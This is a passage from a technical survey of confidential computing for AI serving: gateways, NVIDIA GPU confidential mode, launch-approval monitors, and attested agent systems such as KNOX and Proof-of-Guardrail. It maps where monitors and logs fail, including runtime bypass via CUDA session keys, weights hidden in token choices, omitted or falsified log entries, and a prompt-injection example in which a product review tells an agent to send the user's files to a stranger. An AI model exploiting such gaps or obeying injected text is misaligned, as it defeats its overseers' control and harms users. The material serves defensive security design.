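The guarantee from Xie and colleagues covers where readable text can go, but not where packets can go. The host carries all of the enclave's traffic, and their prototype does not confine the network itself. In the example service, the gateway is the only path out if a lower layer blocks the others.

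The gateway adds 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, 2 from the enclave and the rest from relaying. The delay grows to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request, so it matters more for images than for text. Encryption leaves the size and timing of each chunk visible. Xie and colleagues note that an observer can recover the length of every token in a streamed answer and reconstruct text from the lengths. The operator is well placed to do this. A gateway could pad the chunks, and the operator could not switch the padding off unnoticed because its code would be part of the measured image.

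### Where each control belongs

| Layer | What it can check | What escapes it | Trusted code | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translation (Ratel) | every CPU instruction | meaning of the data | 277,803 lines | roughly 10% on a modern CPU, before policy checks (estimate) |
| Check at loading (Ryoan) | a module's memory accesses, calls and output length | timing, meaning of the output | validator, sandbox and C library | 27–419%, partly simulated |
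| Library operating system (Gramine) | calls made through the library | direct calls, writes to public memory | 100,000 to a million lines for SGX frameworks | 5–6% for Llama 2 |
| Guest-kernel filters | call numbers, file paths, totals | contents, and everything once the kernel falls | the whole guest kernel | usually small |
| Privileged layer (Veil, Erebor) | memory permissions, exits from a sandbox | meaning of the data | about 4,100 lines for Veil | under 2% to 64% for Veil, 4.5–13.2% for Erebor |
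| Gateway | text, customer, destination | files, other connections | 851 lines for a plain relay | about 6 ms per small request |

The classifier rule belongs at the gateway because prompts and answers exist there as complete text linked to a customer. The gateway should hold the key to the customer's encrypted connection so that the runtime cannot answer the customer directly. It should pass a prompt to the runtime only after the classifier allows it. Tool calls should also go through the gateway. A tool that runs inside the virtual machine sends nothing over the network, so the company would have to move it outside or make the runtime call it through the gateway.

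The gateway should also enforce the token cap. A compromised runtime could report too few tokens, so the gateway should count them itself from the text it releases.

The ban on other connections needs two layers. A seccomp filter can stop the runtime from opening a connection, and Landlock can stop it from writing files to the operator's disk, but a kernel exploit defeats both. A privileged layer like Erebor's can hide the runtime's memory from the kernel. If it hides the weights as well as the prompts, a compromised kernel could still open a connection but would have neither to send.

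The privileged layer should also check that the weights are approved, because a check in the runtime or the kernel would fail if that component were compromised. After the runtime loads the weights, the layer should make that memory read-only, hash the contents, and allow the model to run only if the hash is on the approved list. If it hashed the weights first, the runtime could change them before the memory became read-only. Erebor already makes shared memory read-only when a customer's data arrives, so a developer would mainly have to add the hash check.

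The gateway also needs protection from the kernel. It is probably better to put the gateway and the classifier in their own enclave than in the privileged layer, because the classifier and the gateway's network code would enlarge a layer whose main virtue is being small. The customer would then verify the gateway, and the gateway would verify the serving virtual machine before sending it any prompts. Xie and colleagues propose a similar chain of attested enclaves but have not built one.

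The authorised stop has to act both at the gateway and where the runtime submits work to the GPUs. The gateway can immediately stop releasing tokens, which is all a customer would notice, but the model could keep computing. Halting the computation requires a monitor at the point of submission, and none of these systems has one.

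## Extending the monitor's reach to the GPU

To produce one token, the example model does about 140 billion arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The CPU does almost none of them. It sends the GPUs a few hundred requests to run programs and gets back the chosen token's ID. A monitor that rewrites every CPU instruction, as Ratel does, could inspect those requests but none of the GPUs' arithmetic.

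### One token, step by step

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, operates with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they intercepted the traffic between its software and the chip. One token goes roughly like this:

1. The serving runtime decides which customers' requests to advance and prepares their latest tokens. A monitor on the CPU can inspect all of this.
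2. For each GPU program, the runtime specifies the code, the arguments (including the addresses of the weights and the customers' data) and launch settings such as the number of threads. The monitor can check these and refuse the launch.
3. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the request and leaves it in memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches it over the PCIe bus and decrypts it. The monitor can block the request before this step but cannot recall it afterwards.
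4. Thousands of threads run on the GPU, reading weights, storing intermediate results and exchanging partial sums with the other seven GPUs. The CPU takes no part, so the monitor can neither inspect nor refuse an instruction.
5. The GPU sends back the chosen token, encrypted. The runtime decrypts it and turns it into text, which the gateway can still withhold.

The third step is partly conjecture, because much of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, is closed source. But Gu and colleagues found that CUDA handles launches inside the application's process, where the Linux kernel does not observe them, so a seccomp filter would miss nearly all of them.

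### Two ways to bring a GPU inside the boundary

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to extend an enclave to an accelerator. The accelerator can have its own enclave features, which let it decrypt data internally, attest to its state and switch off debugging tools. If it lacks these features, the CPU enclave can take exclusive control of it, either through hardware rules that restrict access or by treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave. Data then crosses the bus unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure.

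An accelerator with its own enclave can receive data in two ways. If only the accelerator can decrypt the prompts and weights, the CPU relays ciphertext and needs no enclave. This keeps the CPU's software out of the trusted computing base, but a monitor on the CPU could not read a prompt or hash a weights file. In the second approach, which NVIDIA's design uses, a CPU enclave decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so the monitor can check everything on the way through.

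### NVIDIA's confidential mode

The H100 was the first commercial GPU with an enclave mode. When it starts in this mode, the driver in the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a secret, then derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also closes most of its control registers to the host. Gu and colleagues scanned these registers and found that the share of reads returning a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with enclave mode off to 0.02% with it on. That left 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do.

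Each GPU carries a secret key that NVIDIA burns in during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive another, which signs its attestation report. A program inside the virtual machine then checks the report:

- It follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, using its own copy of the root certificate so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
- It asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked.
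- It compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver.

The customer does not need to run this check, because the checking program is part of the virtual machine's measured image. A customer who has approved the image knows that the service will reject a fake GPU, provided the image requires the check for all eight GPUs. But the GPU's report covers only its firmware, configuration and driver version, not the programs that the runtime later launches or the weights that it loads.

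Confidential mode also removes tools that a monitor might use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU programs in this mode and that NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers. Both tools could leak a customer's data to the operator.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver sends management commands with unencrypted headers, which a hostile host could edit to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not determine how well CUDA protects the launches themselves, so anyone who relies on launches arriving unaltered is trusting NVIDIA's closed software.

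### Links between GPUs, and direct access to memory

GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, which is faster than the PCIe bus. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU confidential mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone who tapped the links could read or alter the partial sums. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink, and Asad and Grunseid tested this on eight B200 GPUs.

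The example service could also avoid the links by having each GPU hold all the weights and serve its own customers. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB of weights would fit and leave about 43 GB for the key-value cache, which might be too little for long conversations. An H100 has 80 GB and could not hold the weights.

Traffic between the CPU and the GPU still has to pass through shared memory, because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are meant to remove this step. With either one, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and checks its measurements, and the virtual machine accepts or rejects it. If accepted, the GPU can read and write assigned parts of private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the traffic on the bus.

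This was not ready for use in the first half of 2026. Linux gained initial support for device authentication and link encryption in February, with version 6.19. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver still used only the shared-memory route on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their set-up.

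Direct access would make the service faster but harder to monitor. At present, software on the CPU has to encrypt everything it sends to the GPU, and the monitor can inspect the data at that point. With direct access, the monitor would instead have to control which pages of memory the GPU may use. Confidential mode also currently stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid expect direct access to make such reads possible again, but the company would have to keep them disabled because they would let data leave without passing through the gateway.

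### Why transfers cost more than arithmetic

The GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory, so confidential mode hardly slows its arithmetic. The delay comes from sending it work. Submitting a program to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. If the runtime makes n submissions per step, where a step produces one token for each request in the batch, the added time is about

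n × 12 microseconds.

With a 9-billion-parameter model and a batch of eight, Asad and Grunseid measured an increase in step time from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, about the delay that 185 submissions would add. A larger batch makes each step longer, so this fixed delay is a smaller share of it. With eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, however, each submission took about 31 microseconds.

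Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a whole step's programs as a CUDA graph and submitting the recording at once. In a bare test program with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long with separate launches and 1.04 times as long with a single recording. Recording should also reduce the monitoring work, because the monitor could check every program in the recording once, forbid later edits, and then confirm at each step only that the runtime is replaying an approved recording.

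Reading tokens back from the GPU also causes a delay. Serving software normally copies the last token to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. In the unmodified SGLang serving framework, this reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's speed by more than a third. Asad and Grunseid recovered nearly all of the lost speed by moving the copying to a separate thread.

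When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange. Encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 11% to 18% and made small writes take four times as long. The rate for one common operation, adding up the GPUs' partial results, fell from 185 to 156 GB a second. That is a 16% drop, although the paper reports 10%.

The first row of the table comes from Chrapek and colleagues and the rest from Asad and Grunseid.

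| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 1 H100 | various batches and prompt lengths | under 10% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 requests, modified software | under 1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 1 B200 | 16 requests, then 64 | 2.8%, then 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 4 B200s | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
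| MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 8 B200s | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 8 B200s | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 8 B200s | 32 requests, prompts of 4,000 tokens, then 32,000 | 11%, then 2% |

Overhead depends less on the model's size than on the software and how the GPUs divide the work. Short answers slow down most on eight GPUs because processing the prompt requires a large exchange over NVLink, and generating a short answer adds little work over which to spread that delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on a single H200, where the overhead of an 8-billion-parameter model shrank as batches and prompts grew.

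The 72-billion-parameter result is encouraging for the example service if each GPU holds its own copy of the model. If the GPUs share one copy, a slowdown of a few percent is a guess, because MiniMax-M2.7 uses only 6 billion of its parameters for each token, while the example model uses all 70 billion.

Loading the weights is slow but rare. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer rates of about 10 GB a second per GPU in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. Even at the lower protected rate, each GPU would receive its 17.5 GB share of the weights in five seconds. The delay would matter more if the service loaded a fallback model whenever a classifier flagged a request. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which swapping models was faster without confidential mode.

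### Rewriting GPU programs as they run

NVBit, a research tool from NVIDIA, is a GPU counterpart of dynamic binary translation. It inserts extra instructions into a GPU program's machine code when the program loads. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) combines NVBit with DynamoRIO, the engine inside Ratel, to record the path that a program takes through the CPU and the GPU. Since a GPU runs threads in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, one record can cover a whole group.

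In tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, recording every block of instructions made eight image-processing networks 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. The results may not carry over to a data centre, but if the example service ran 15.5 times slower, it would need 124 GPUs to match the speed of eight without recording.

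This WarpGuard is not a reference monitor because it reports a bad jump to a verifier only after the jump has happened, and it keeps its records in GPU memory, where the program it observes could overwrite them. *WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents an unrelated system with the same name, which checks certain jumps just before they happen and halts the program if the destination is wrong. With NVBit, programs took nine to ten times as long. Almost all of the slowdown came from NVBit, since each part of the checking added less than 1.3%. Patching programs in advance avoids NVBit's overhead, but the patcher found jumps it could protect in only 17 of 59 compiled GPU programs.

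Neither system checks every memory access, and neither ran in an enclave. Both trust the host's operating system and GPU driver. NVBit might not work in confidential mode, since NVIDIA's own tracing does not. Ratel seems to have no GPU equivalent.

*ShadowScope* (2025) avoids rewriting the GPU program by comparing its side-channel signals with those of a known-good run. A version with additional hardware on the chip slowed programs by only 4.6%. ShadowScope can detect a compromised program, but it cannot block an operation before it happens.

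### Approving programs before launch

The launch is the last point at which a CPU-side monitor can refuse a GPU program, and nothing in NVIDIA's software checks that the program is the intended one. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries several legitimate vision models. An attacker who swaps the obstacle detector for a model trained on another task could make the robot report a clear path without altering any program. They propose listing the hashes and thread settings of the permitted programs for each place in the CPU's code that launches a GPU program.

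The prototype needs work before it could serve as a monitor. It prints the launches for a person to compare with the list. Its hash covers only the position and type of each instruction, so a changed constant might go unnoticed. The fast hash function it uses also does not resist deliberate collisions. A cryptographic hash of the whole program would fix both problems. Lindenmeier and colleagues also exclude programs that the software compiles while running, as PyTorch sometimes does, so the company would have to compile all its GPU programs in advance.

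Besides checking a program's hash and thread settings, the monitor has to check the addresses in its arguments, because these determine which memory the program uses. An approved program that copies data can overwrite the approved weights if the runtime gives it the wrong destination. To check addresses, the monitor needs its own map of where the weights and each customer's data are.

The monitor must also be impossible to bypass. Gu and colleagues intercepted CUDA's encryption by substituting their own version of a standard library, which shows that the traffic can be inspected. But CUDA keeps its session keys in the application's process, so an attacker who took over the runtime could use them to submit work without calling the monitor. To prevent this, the company would have to run CUDA in a separate process that holds the keys, and block the runtime's access to the GPU. If each launch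 took two of Veil's privilege switches, the check would add about 5 microseconds, less than half of what confidential mode already adds.

Even then, the monitor controls only which programs start. NVIDIA's GPU memory has no setting that stops data from running as code, so a bug in an approved program could let an attacker run instructions that nobody hashed. One answer is to validate GPU programs with static analysis when they load, as Honeycomb did in 2023, much as Ryoan does for CPU programs. If the analysis proves that a program can write only to its own buffers, it also rules out this kind of attack. The proof is harder when the program computes addresses from data, as in key-value cache lookups.

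Complete mediation is therefore possible in principle for launches but not, at present, for the instructions that follow them.

### Checking the result instead

A monitor can sometimes check the GPU's answer without observing how the GPU reached it. Suppose the GPU claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The CPU picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

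Each test takes about 3n² multiplications, while recomputing the product the ordinary way takes n³. If the product C is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of exposing the error, so 20 tests would miss it less than once in a million. With rounded numbers, the test also needs a tolerance, so small changes to C could go undetected.

Chen and colleagues built on this idea to check language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from inside a TDX virtual machine, with an ordinary, untrusted GPU. For long prompts and answers, their system was two to five times faster than running the model entirely in the CPU enclave, a modest gain for adding a GPU. It protects only the correctness of the result, because the weights and prompts are exposed on the GPU. It would suit a service that runs an open-weight model on public inputs better than the example service.

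### What remains unseen on eight GPUs

Suppose the company uses confidential mode and approves every launch. The monitor would still miss the following:

| Unseen operation | Control that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Instructions within a GPU program | approved weights, and the classifier if it shares these GPUs |
| Changes to the weights after loading | approved weights |
| Exchanges between GPUs | approved weights, since altered sums can act like altered weights |
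| Mixing of customers' data in GPU memory | none of the five, only the separate promise of privacy between customers |
| Work in progress when a stop arrives | authorised stop |

The token cap does not depend on any of these, because the gateway counts tokens in the text it releases. The ban on other connections doesn't either, because in confidential mode a GPU program that tries to reach memory outside the protected region causes a fault, so it cannot send data out by itself. The program could still hide weights in its choice of tokens, and detecting that would require recomputation on another machine.

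The classifier also works on text that passes through the CPU, as long as it runs in its own enclave. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses a similar division for AI agents, in which a monitor in a TDX virtual machine checks tool calls while the model runs on an H100.

The monitor stops the model by refusing the next submission, so the stop depends on the GPUs only while they finish the current step and perhaps one more that the runtime has already queued. In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU tests with 64 requests at once, a step took between 8 and 22 milliseconds in confidential mode. The monitor should refuse any GPU program designed to run for many steps without returning to the CPU.

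Only the weights control has a real gap. The monitor can hash the weights in the virtual machine's private memory just before the driver encrypts them for the GPU, but it cannot make them read-only once they arrive. It could detect a lasting substitution, though not prevent one, by having the GPU's copying hardware send the weights back at unpredictable times and hashing them again. If the timing were predictable, an attacker could restore the approved weights just before each check. At 10 GB a second, each GPU would return its 17.5 GB in about two seconds, and all eight could do so at once.

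## Enforcing rules on prompts, answers and tool calls

Prompts, answers and tool calls pass through software on the CPU, where a monitor can read and block them. This makes it easier to enforce rules on them than on a GPU's arithmetic, and researchers have built attested systems to do so. KNOX checks an AI agent's tool calls against a plan. Proof-of-Guardrail gives users evidence that a safety check ran on an agent's answer.

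When a company promises that every answer passes a classifier, a customer may assume that the check ran, covered everything it should have, and gave correct verdicts. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Proof that the classifier approved one answer does not show that it checked the others, or that the approved answer was harmless.

### A plan that outside text cannot change

Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX as a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment where regulators observe an AI system before its release. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, but does not specify the technology. Regulators need evidence of how the system behaves, and the company wants to keep its weights secret. KNOX therefore runs the system in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 in confidential mode, and gives regulators a signed record instead of the model.

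The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some product reviews and email the summary to a colleague. One review might tell the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner reads only the user's prompt and lists the tool calls the task should need. The executor makes the calls and reads the reviews, so a malicious review can mislead the executor but can't change the plan, which has already been made.

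The planner's output is a manifest with four kinds of rule:

- **Tool calls.** Each call must match the next one on the list in its tool, parameters and position.
- **Regulations.** Any disclosure of data must comply with the laws named in the manifest. The prototype covers the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA, which protects health information in the United States.
- **System calls.** The executor may use only the system calls, file paths and resources that the planned tools need.
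- **Stopping.** The run ends at a time limit, a resource cap or an outside signal.

In one example, the agent summarises a file with a terminal command and emails the result to an auditor. The manifest permits those two tool calls in that order, within eight turns. If no tool in the plan started programs, as the terminal does, the manifest would not permit the system call for starting one.

Exact matching requires the planner to know every parameter before any tool runs, which seems to rule out tasks like replying to whoever wrote the latest message. The example manifest also fixes the email's recipient but not its text, so if the monitor compares only the listed parameters, a hostile file could still change what the auditor reads.

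A tool call goes like this:

1. The executor proposes a call.
2. The monitor hashes the call and compares the result with the hash of the next call in the plan.
3. If the call would disclose data, the monitor extracts the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms of the transfer. It gives these to a second language model, the judge, with the text of the regulation.
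4. The judge labels the disclosure compliant, non-compliant or not applicable.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs and the monitor logs the output. Otherwise, the monitor logs a blocked call.

Suppose a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company instead, a different provision would apply and the verdict would change, even if the other four facts stayed the same.

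The monitor blocks a disclosure only if the judge labels it non-compliant. If the judge labels it "not applicable", the monitor allows the disclosure and leaves a person to review it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the monitor would hold the data until the review was complete.

### A chain of verdicts under one quote

KNOX links its log entries with the kind of hash chain that enclaves use to measure software at start-up. For entry i, let nᵢ be its sequence number and mᵢ the hash of its contents. The chain's value after that entry is

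cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ nᵢ ‖ mᵢ),

starting from c₀, the hash of an empty input. KNOX makes separate entries for calls, checks and outputs, but a simplified log with three entries shows how the chain works:

1. The agent summarises a file and the monitor allows it: c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ 1 ‖ m₁).
2. The agent tries to email the file to a stranger and the monitor blocks it: c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ 2 ‖ m₂).
3. The agent emails the summary to the auditor and the monitor allows it: c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ 3 ‖ m₃).

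If the company deletes the blocked attempt and renumbers the last entry, the chain ends in H(c₁ ‖ 2 ‖ m₃) instead of c₃. The company could still invent a log and compute a consistent chain for it, so the hardware produces a quote that covers c₃ at the end of a run. The same quote covers a hash of the log's branching structure, which reveals whether any cooperating agent's record is missing.

A regulator recomputes the chain and compares its final value with the one in the quote. The regulator also checks the hashes of the planner's, executor's and judge's weights. Finally, the regulator confirms that every allowed call matches the manifest and that every failed check led to a blocked call. Several regulators can do this independently and offline, without access to the weights.

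The quote covers only runs that finish. If the virtual machine crashes or the host kills it, KNOX loses the whole run, including any partly produced attestations. The operator controls the host, so it could kill a run that was going badly and start again. This would undermine one use that Duddu and colleagues propose, in which regulators approve a system if its share of blocked actions stays below a threshold. Regulators could prevent this by issuing the test prompts themselves and counting every unfinished run as a failure.

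### What the rules stopped

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 flows, each a test case in which an agent moves information. They wrote ten flows for each of 40 toolkits, such as Gmail and Slack, from a prompt-injection benchmark with 333 tools. The tools returned placeholder responses instead of calling real services. The executors were three open-weight models with 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters.

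The rules on tool calls and stopping blocked every attempted violation and allowed every permitted action. This was expected, because the rules check whether two hashes match, which leaves no borderline cases. The result shows that the software works as designed, but provides little evidence about attacks that stay within the plan.

The regulation rule depends on the judge, a model with 9 billion parameters. Duddu and colleagues tested it on 150 of the flows, half of them compliant.

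| Executor | Violations blocked | Compliant disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral 3, 14B | 100% | 90% |

All three executors had the same judge, so the differences presumably come from what each one tried to disclose. The scores count only flows in which the executor sent protected data, so some percentages may rest on few cases. For example, 81.8% could be nine out of eleven. The results hardly changed across 13 arrangements of tasks and agents, but every arrangement reused the same flows, so this consistency adds little independent evidence.

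### Calls made inside a running tool

KNOX's monitor checks a tool call before the tool starts, but it cannot inspect the system calls the tool makes while running. In the system-call test of 100 forbidden actions, the monitor alone prevented 74%. It stopped every forbidden action in the tool call itself, but only 48% of those made from inside a tool. These percentages imply 50 actions of each kind. When Duddu and colleagues added kernel filters (seccomp and Landlock), all 100 actions failed.

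Even the 48% probably overstates the monitor's effectiveness, since it could not inspect those calls. Duddu and colleagues call the figure a baseline, which suggests that about half the calls would have failed without the monitor, perhaps because the process lacked the necessary privileges.

The example service faces the same problem if it runs tools inside its virtual machine. A gateway that checks every tool request has complete mediation of the requests, but not of what the tools do. For example, a hostile document could trigger a bug in a document converter and make it read another customer's files, even though the conversion request was legitimate.

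KNOX provides weaker evidence for the filters than for the monitor. The TDX quote covers the kernel and other software measured at launch, but KNOX creates new filters for each prompt. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the quote alone cannot verify that KNOX installed them. The signed manifest and the measured code provide indirect evidence. The manifest shows which system calls the filters should permit, and an auditor could read the code to confirm that it always installs the filters.

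The proposed fix is to add a hash of the filters to one of TDX's runtime measurement registers, which software can extend after launch. Until someone builds this, the paper also goes too far in saying that a regulator can confirm offline that the kernel enforced the rules on network access.

The threat model limits the results further. Duddu and colleagues treat the host as untrusted, but their adversary can change only the outside content that the executor reads. They assume the planner and executor are standard open-weight models from trusted sources. A company that wanted to deceive regulators might instead train a planner to write permissive manifests, which would pass every check of the log. The hash of the planner's weights would help only if regulators knew which planner to expect or could test the planner themselves.

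KNOX also runs the monitor and the executor in the same virtual machine, so an exploit that takes over the kernel could reach the monitor. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Omega, a system for AMD processors and H100 GPUs that, like Veil, uses AMD's privilege levels. The agents run at a less privileged level than the software that enforces the policy and keeps the log, so a compromised agent cannot alter either.

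### What the one percent leaves out

With all four rules active, KNOX added at most 0.42% to the running time. Any single rule on its own added at most 0.7%. A hardware quote took about 4 milliseconds, and the runs lasted from a few seconds to several minutes.

These figures exclude the enclave's own overhead, which Duddu and colleagues put at less than 7%, citing earlier studies. They also seem to exclude the judge's running time. The paper defines the overhead of the checks as involving no model, and the baseline was 29 to 231 seconds for the regulation tests, compared with 6 to 117 seconds for the tool-call tests. Some of that difference comes from the test cases, and some probably comes from the judge's running time. A company that added such a judge to an existing service would see a delay well above 1%.

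### Proving that a safety check ran

Proof-of-Guardrail deals with a developer who advertises a safety check and then skips it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, call the check a guardrail. The developer wants to keep the agent private, including its instructions, but is willing to use a guardrail with public source code. The system works like this:

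1. The developer puts the guardrail in a wrapper program, also public, and loads the wrapper into an enclave, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
4. The enclave signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and H(x, r), the hash of the user's input x and the response r.
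5. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and the hash with the text sent and received.

In the prototype, the agent can reach a language model only through a small server inside the enclave, and that server applies the guardrail. The guardrail therefore covers all the agent's exchanges with the model, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the server. An agent that can run commands in the enclave might be able to tamper with it. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to text that cannot execute.

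The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service. Amazon's hypervisor isolates the enclave from the developer's other software, and Amazon vouches for the measurement. Users must therefore trust Amazon's hypervisor, a requirement that TDX is designed to remove. Nitro can protect users from a developer who rents a machine from Amazon, but not from Amazon itself.

Jin and colleagues simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change. As with KNOX's exact-match rules, this confirms that the implementation works. The researchers did not simulate attacks on the enclave or attempts to fool the guardrail.

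The agent took 25% to 38% longer to respond in the enclave, and the guardrails took 28% to 30% longer. In one test, the average response time rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Individual times varied widely, partly because outside services did much of the work, so these percentages are rough. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds. That is acceptable for a chatbot with one user but not for a large service. If the example service's answers averaged 100 tokens, it would produce 100 answers a second, which would need almost ten seconds of attestation work. KNOX avoids this by creating a signing key inside the enclave and having the hardware attest to the key once. Each signature then takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so signing 100 answers a second would use about 1% of one core's time.

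### What the proof leaves out

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and the content classifier, Llama Guard 3, both ran behind outside APIs. The researchers reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to model providers. The signed document shows that the wrapper sent the text to a particular service and handled the reply according to its code, but not which weights produced the reply.

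Jin and colleagues suggest having the wrapper accept only a specific security certificate, to confirm that it has reached the genuine service. They leave users to decide whether to trust that service. KNOX's evidence is stronger because the judge runs inside the attested system and the log includes a hash of its weights.

For a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, Jin and colleagues gave the agent a tool for requesting attestations, which it can use when a user asks or when a question seems important. This version signs only the response, not the user's input. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The attestation shows that the response passed through the guardrail, but not which question it answered. A dishonest developer could therefore reuse an approved answer from another conversation,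 which would be especially misleading if the answer were just "yes". Signing the question and a nonce along with the answer would prevent this.

### When a verified log is incomplete

Proving that a check covered everything is harder than proving that it ran. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why a company's own log is not enough. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. If it also sent an unapproved email and left it out, the log would be identical, so no reliable procedure that reads only the log can conclude that every email had approval. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would reveal an omission, such as records from a mail gateway that the agent cannot bypass.

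Refuting the claim takes much less. A single email that demonstrably lacked approval is enough, however many other records are missing.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by a harness, the software that runs an agent and records what it does. They made the harness falsify its records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain verified every time. In a separate experiment, they compared altered and clean records with a second log kept by software outside the harness. This comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

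Omissions also happen without deception. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. When the model's reply contained several calls, or a call with an argument the harness did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Attestation helps because it identifies the code that writes the log. If an auditor has read KNOX's monitor and found that it records every call it receives, the company cannot secretly replace it with one that omits some calls. But calls made inside a running tool never reach the monitor, so they don't appear in the log.

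A log can also lose entries in a crash. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a service that rules on agents' tool calls and saves each decision before returning it. If the service cannot save a decision, it does not return one. Shaw put the service through 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, and every decision it returned was in the log. Shaw then configured the database to confirm each entry before storing it safely. Crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, yet the hash chains still verified, because a chain remains valid when its newest entries are removed.

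Even the more careful version recorded 287 decisions for requests that got no answer and 4,548 that arrived after the client's deadline. An entry therefore shows that the monitor allowed a call but doesn't prove that the call took place.

Saving every decision before answering takes time. Each new log entry had to wait for the previous one, so on Shaw's laptop one customer's log could handle a median of only 58.5 decisions a second while keeping nearly all responses under half a second. At 100 answers a second, the example service would make 200 decisions a second, one for each prompt and one for each answer. A server should be faster than a laptop, and the service could keep a separate chain for each customer. With four customers, Shaw's system handled about three times as many decisions as with one.

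Someone with full access to the log could also rewrite the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorisation system for AI agents, notes that only a copy of the chain's latest hash, kept elsewhere, would reveal this. KNOX's final quote serves the same purpose once a regulator has it. A service that runs continuously has no natural end at which to produce a final quote, so it would need to send signed hashes to an outside party at regular intervals.

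### How often the check is right

Attestation doesn't make a classifier more accurate. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot. Its recall, the share of unsafe content that it flagged, was 0.54. Its precision, the share of flagged content that was actually unsafe, was 0.59. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56.

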